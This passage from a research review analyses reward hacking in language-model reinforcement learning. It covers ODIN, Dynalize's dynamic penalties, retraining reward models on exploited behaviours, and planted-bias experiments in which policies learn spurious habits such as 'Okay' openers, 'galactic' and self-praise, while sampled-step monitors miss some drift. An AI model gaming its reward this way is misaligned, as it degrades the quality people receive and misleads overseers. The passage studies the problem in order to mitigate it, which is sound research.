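*ODIN* (2024) trains a reward model with two outputs whose sum must predict the preference. An extra loss term pushes one output's correlation with length towards zero and the other's towards one, and policy training uses only the first. At equal average length, the resulting policies did better with a language-model judge than policies trained on an ordinary reward model, even after an extensive search over training settings and length penalties. However, the paper measures reward hacking by length, so a policy that switched to bold type or flattery without writing more would have counted as a success if the judge also favored those features.

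Lamparth and colleagues also measured other features in their length-penalty runs, and stated confidence rose as responses got shorter. General-purpose remedies have also fallen short. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) used preference data in which the better responses tended to contain the word "AI". Three reward models meant to resist reward hacking (InfoRM, WARM and RRM) all still favored the word, and policy training raised the share of responses containing it to as much as 59%, 100% and 67%, respectively.

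### Training on the reward model alone

Baldo and colleagues provide the most direct test so far. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a released chat model, on two tasks. In clinical counseling, the policy wrote the next reply to a patient, and a proprietary reward model scored it. This reward model was trained on preferences derived from clinical psychologists' annotations. In creative writing, the policy wrote short stories, and a public reward model trained on human preferences between stories scored them. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 512 responses per step.

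Baldo and colleagues measured quality with separate benchmarks. MindEval simulates conversations with 50 patients, and a language model rates the counselor from 1 to 6 on five criteria. In EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a language model rates 96 stories, and the result is scaled from 0 to 100. Baldo and colleagues treat a benchmark score that falls while the reward model score rises as the sign of reward hacking. The table also includes Dynalize, their method of adding penalties during training.

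| Benchmark | Training | Best checkpoint | Average over steps 150–200 | Step 200 | Reward model score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindEval | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| EQ-Bench | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

When trained against the reward model alone, both policies improved at first, then got worse while their reward kept rising. In counseling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In creative writing, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

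The fall in counseling quality was largely stylistic. About half of it came from a single MindEval criterion for whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and templates. The score on that criterion dropped from 3.29 at the best checkpoint to 2.52 late in training, while clinical accuracy dropped only from 3.66 to 3.54.

The habits also spread to the reasoning that the policy writes before it answers, which the reward model never scored. In creative writing, the share of reasoning passages that named r/WritingPrompts, the online forum the prompts came from, grew from 1% to 59%.

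Baldo and colleagues also tried training on longer conversations with a simulated patient, in which the policy wrote up to four replies. The reward model scored each reply with the earlier ones included in its input, so it could in principle penalize a fourth "Okay" in a row. The MindEval score still rose and then fell. Including the earlier replies evidently wasn't enough, perhaps because the reward model's training data contained few conversations with such repetitive counselors.

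### Penalties that change during training

Dynalize leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts penalties from its score. At training step t the reward is

r(x, y) − λ · (number of active penalties that y triggers)

with λ = 0.5. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for flaws that the higher-scoring ones share. If it finds one in responses to at least two prompts, it writes a description, and a second check discards descriptions that duplicate an active penalty. A smaller language model then checks every new response against the active list. A penalty leaves the list when no sampled response triggers it any more.

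In the earlier GRPO example, four of 16 equally good replies earned an extra 0.4 points for their opening word. A penalty of 0.5 turns that bonus into a loss of 0.1, so their advantage changes from +0.3 to −0.075 and the opening word becomes less common. Because the penalty doesn't grow with the reward model's error, a bonus of 0.8 would still leave the four replies ahead, and the opening word would keep becoming more common, only more slowly.

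Dynalize uses a language model to judge every response the policy produces, so unlike augmentation, it doesn't depend on generalization from examples. However, it can act only after a habit has appeared. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) also argues for monitoring during training, on the grounds that existing remedies typically need prior knowledge of the spurious feature or repair the reward model only once.

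Late in training, the policy trained with Dynalize scored 3.84 on MindEval, compared with 3.39 for the policy trained with the reward model alone. Dynalize slowed the decline, but its policy's scores still fell slightly from their peaks on both benchmarks. On held-out conversations, over 90% of replies from the policy trained without penalties showed at least one of the 20 behaviors Dynalize had found, and the average reply showed more than four. Dynalize reduced that average to fewer than two.

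Penalties against unrelated behaviors did not visibly slow the growth of "Okay" as an opening word. Under Dynalize, the share of replies opening with it grew just as it had without penalties until a penalty that explicitly covered it took effect. This was probably the one accepted at step 47, whose description gives "Okay, so" as an example. By then Dynalize had accepted five other penalties, against behaviors such as padding, restating the patient's words and asking several questions at once.

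Some of the measured gain may reflect preferences that language models share. GLM 5.2 proposed the penalties, played the patients and judged the conversations. Its instructions for finding penalties mention formulaic openers and templated structure, which closely resemble what the MindEval criterion on natural language marks down. That criterion accounts for about half of Dynalize's late advantage. Two other language models rated the same conversations, with gaps of 0.46 and 0.64 points, so the result doesn't depend on one judge. But they applied the same criteria, and no human rated the replies.

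### Retraining the reward model on what the policy exploited

Baldo and colleagues then asked whether the 20 behaviors could be trained out of the reward model. They selected responses recorded during policy training that triggered no penalty and scored above the 75th percentile on the original reward model. They paired each with a response to the same prompt that triggered at least one penalty, and labeled the penalty-free response as better. They added the resulting 15,000 or so pairs to the roughly 30,000 original ones and trained a new reward model on the combined set.

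Accuracy on the ordinary test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When Baldo and colleagues trained a policy against the new reward model, the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. A Dynalize run with the new reward model did better than training on that reward model alone. It also produced 15 penalties, which they describe as mostly different from the first 20. They conclude that a policy is likely to find other exploits even after developers correct specific biases.

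The repeated rise and fall is the firmest part of this result. The decline happened even though a third of the new training set consisted of pairs aimed at behaviors this kind of policy had exploited, which is better targeting than most developers could manage in advance. Test accuracy was unchanged, so it did not help predict the decline.

It is less clear that the policy moved on to new exploits. The descriptions of the 15 behaviors overlap with the first list more than their titles suggest. They fall roughly into these groups:

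| Relation to the first list | Behaviors found with the retrained reward model |
|---|---|
| Already on it (6) | Long explanations of clinical reasons; restating the patient's words (listed twice); several questions at once (listed twice); questions that contain a menu of answers |
| Closely related (5) | Praising the patient's insight as "useful"; interpreting beyond what the patient said; an interpretation placed before a question; long hypothetical scenarios; detailed action plans |
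| No clear counterpart (4) | Replies of one word or a fragment; generic sign-offs; asking how an activity felt before the patient has tried it; abstract questions about inner experience |

The six features in the top row differ from the earlier ones at most in degree, and one has the same title as before, "Stacked multi-part questions". The retrained reward model apparently failed to ignore these six, although its training pairs had covered them. The five related features belong to the middle grade of unseen style, where a feature differs from the trained one but shares much with it. Only four look unrelated. Some assignments are debatable. For example, praise for an insight could count as new.

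Two of those four may be a side effect of the retraining. Most of the original 20 penalties describe replies that are longer than necessary, so responses that triggered none of them were probably shorter than the ones they were paired with. A reward model could learn from such pairs that short replies are better. One of the first behaviors found in the new run was replying with only "Night." or "Talk soon.", which would be another case of overcorrection.

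### What the retraining experiment can't separate

Two runs against the same reward model might also produce different lists, since the language model that writes the penalties sees only 32 responses at a time. The training run on longer conversations gives a rough idea of how much variation to expect, because it used the original reward model. By the same sorting, six of its 13 behaviors were already on the first list, five were closely related to behaviors on it, and two had no clear counterpart. The overlap is about the same as after retraining. The comparison is not a clean control, because the longer conversations could also have changed the policy's behavior, but it suggests that a new list of penalties is weak evidence of new exploits. Repeating the original run with a different random seed would give a better baseline.

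The recurring behaviors are also somewhat ambiguous because the instructions for finding penalties name "length inflation" and "stacking multiple questions" as typical patterns. A language model told to look for these may report them in any run, even if they have become less common.

Lamparth and colleagues use the term *bias substitution* when a correction changes an untargeted spurious feature in the policy's responses while quality stays the same or falls. Baldo and colleagues list old and new behaviors but do not report how often both sets occurred in policies trained on each reward model alone. Those rates would be more informative than the lists because they would show whether the old behaviors declined and the new ones increased. Baldo and colleagues had already counted the first 20 behaviors in one such policy, so checking both policies for all 35 would take little extra work.

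The rule for choosing pairs could also have preserved biases that no penalty covered, because every preferred response had to score in the top quarter on the original reward model. Suppose 10% of responses have an unpenalized habit that earns an undeserved 0.64 points, and the other responses' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. About 18% of the top quarter then have the habit. If 10% of rejected responses have it, the preferred response is the one with the habit in about two-thirds of the pairs where only one has it. In the toy reward model, those pairs alone would lead to a bonus of about 0.7, slightly more than the original 0.64, so the new data would teach the reward model to keep the bias.

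This makes the experiment a poor stand-in for carefully built style augmentation. Unlike counterfactual pairs, the paired responses differed in wording, length, content and tone at once. Choosing the preferred responses by human rating, or editing a single behavior out of each response, might have worked better. But even perfectly controlled pairs can leave a policy with something to exploit, as in the first linear example, where suppressing bullets shifted weight to headings.

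Baldo and colleagues retrained only one reward model, for one task. The reward model is proprietary and the conversations are private, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly. Creative writing would be the obvious place to try again, because its prompts and reward model are public. Counseling may also be an unusually hard case, because a good reply depends heavily on tone and contains little that a reward model can check against facts. The linear example also predicts more exploitation of style when the content signal is weak.

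### Which uncovered feature a policy finds

A reward model probably has many uncovered biases, and a policy won't exploit all of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied which ones take hold by planting the biases themselves. Their reward came from a language model that scores responses against a written rubric, not from a preference reward model. They added 0.5 points whenever a second language model detected a chosen feature:

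score = rubric score + α · (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0), with α = 0.5

They then measured quality by the rubric score alone. They trained Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model than the one in the counseling experiment, on instruction-following tasks and on health questions. They did one run for each of four features on each dataset, for eight runs in total. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise, and a fixed format, which was a three-part structure on the instruction-following tasks.

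Exploitation began in six of the eight. The table gives the step at which it began, defined as the point when the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature had both passed set thresholds. The odds ratio comes from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. It divides the odds of finding the feature in successful responses by the odds in unsuccessful ones, so a value below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful responses.

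| Dataset | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Start of exploitation (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| | Blessing phrases | – | None |
| Health questions | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| | Fixed format | – | None |

Within each dataset, features that correlated with success took hold earlier. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that training on the real task reinforces such a feature along with good answers, which makes it more common and easier to exploit. This pattern is plausible but not established, since there were only six runs and self-praise came last in both datasets. If it holds, it is a problem for style augmentation. Reward models pick up styles that correlate with preferred answers, so a policy is likely to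 find the styles a developer failed to cover early in training.

Once exploitation began, the planted feature spread quickly in five of the six runs, gaining at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The exception was the fixed format on instruction-following tasks, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. The researchers hypothesize that the small model had difficulty producing the format. When they asked it directly for each feature, it produced the format in 66% of attempts and the other three features in 95% to 100%.

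That difference fits the hypothesis but rests on one feature. The two runs without any exploitation suggest that being able to produce a feature when asked is only part of the explanation. Qwen3-4B produced blessing phrases 98.7% of the time when asked, and they spread early in training on health questions, where a kind closing remark is natural. They never spread on instruction-following tasks. Wang, Hao and colleagues think that the phrases were too rare on those tasks for the policy to find the bonus, as was the fixed format on health questions. They add that longer training might have changed this.

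A policy therefore seems to exploit a feature only if the reward model scores the feature higher than it deserves and the policy produces it often enough without being asked. How often the policy produces it depends on the policy and the task as well as on the reward model. Two developers could therefore use the same repaired reward model and get different exploits, or one could get none during a short run.

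Wang, Hao and colleagues repeated some runs with α, the size of the bonus, at 0.3 and 1.0. A larger bonus sped up discovery, but the format still took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. They see this as further evidence that difficulty, not reward, determined the pace. The training algorithm may also have contributed, because the original form of GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of scores in the group, which partly cancels the effect of a larger bonus. In either case, augmentation that only shrinks a style bonus could delay the exploit without slowing its spread once it starts. However, all three bonuses were large, and a much smaller one might have a different effect.

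These experiments also show that a language-model judge can miss the damage. On a strict instruction-following benchmark, the policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without any planted bias. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares whole responses, the policy trained with the bonus scored higher, at 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that the judge shares some of the preferences the policy had learned to exploit. Quality in the counseling experiment could likewise have begun to fall before MindEval scores showed it.

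Language models also have difficulty noticing gradual changes. In tests by Wang, Hao and colleagues, monitors that looked at sampled training steps one at a time missed the exploitation in three of the six runs, while agents that could compare early and late responses detected it in all six. Dynalize's proposer reads responses from a single recent step, so it might miss a drift that is obvious only in comparison with the starting policy.

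Longer training can find rarer features. Each counseling run produced 102,400 responses. A habit that starts in one response per thousand would appear about 100 times in such a run even if it never became more common, which gives the reward model many chances to reinforce it. A habit that starts in one response per million has only about a 10% chance of appearing at all, so the run could easily miss it even if the reward model would give it a large bonus. A run 50 times as long would almost certainly produce the habit at least once, though a single appearance might not be enough for it to spread.
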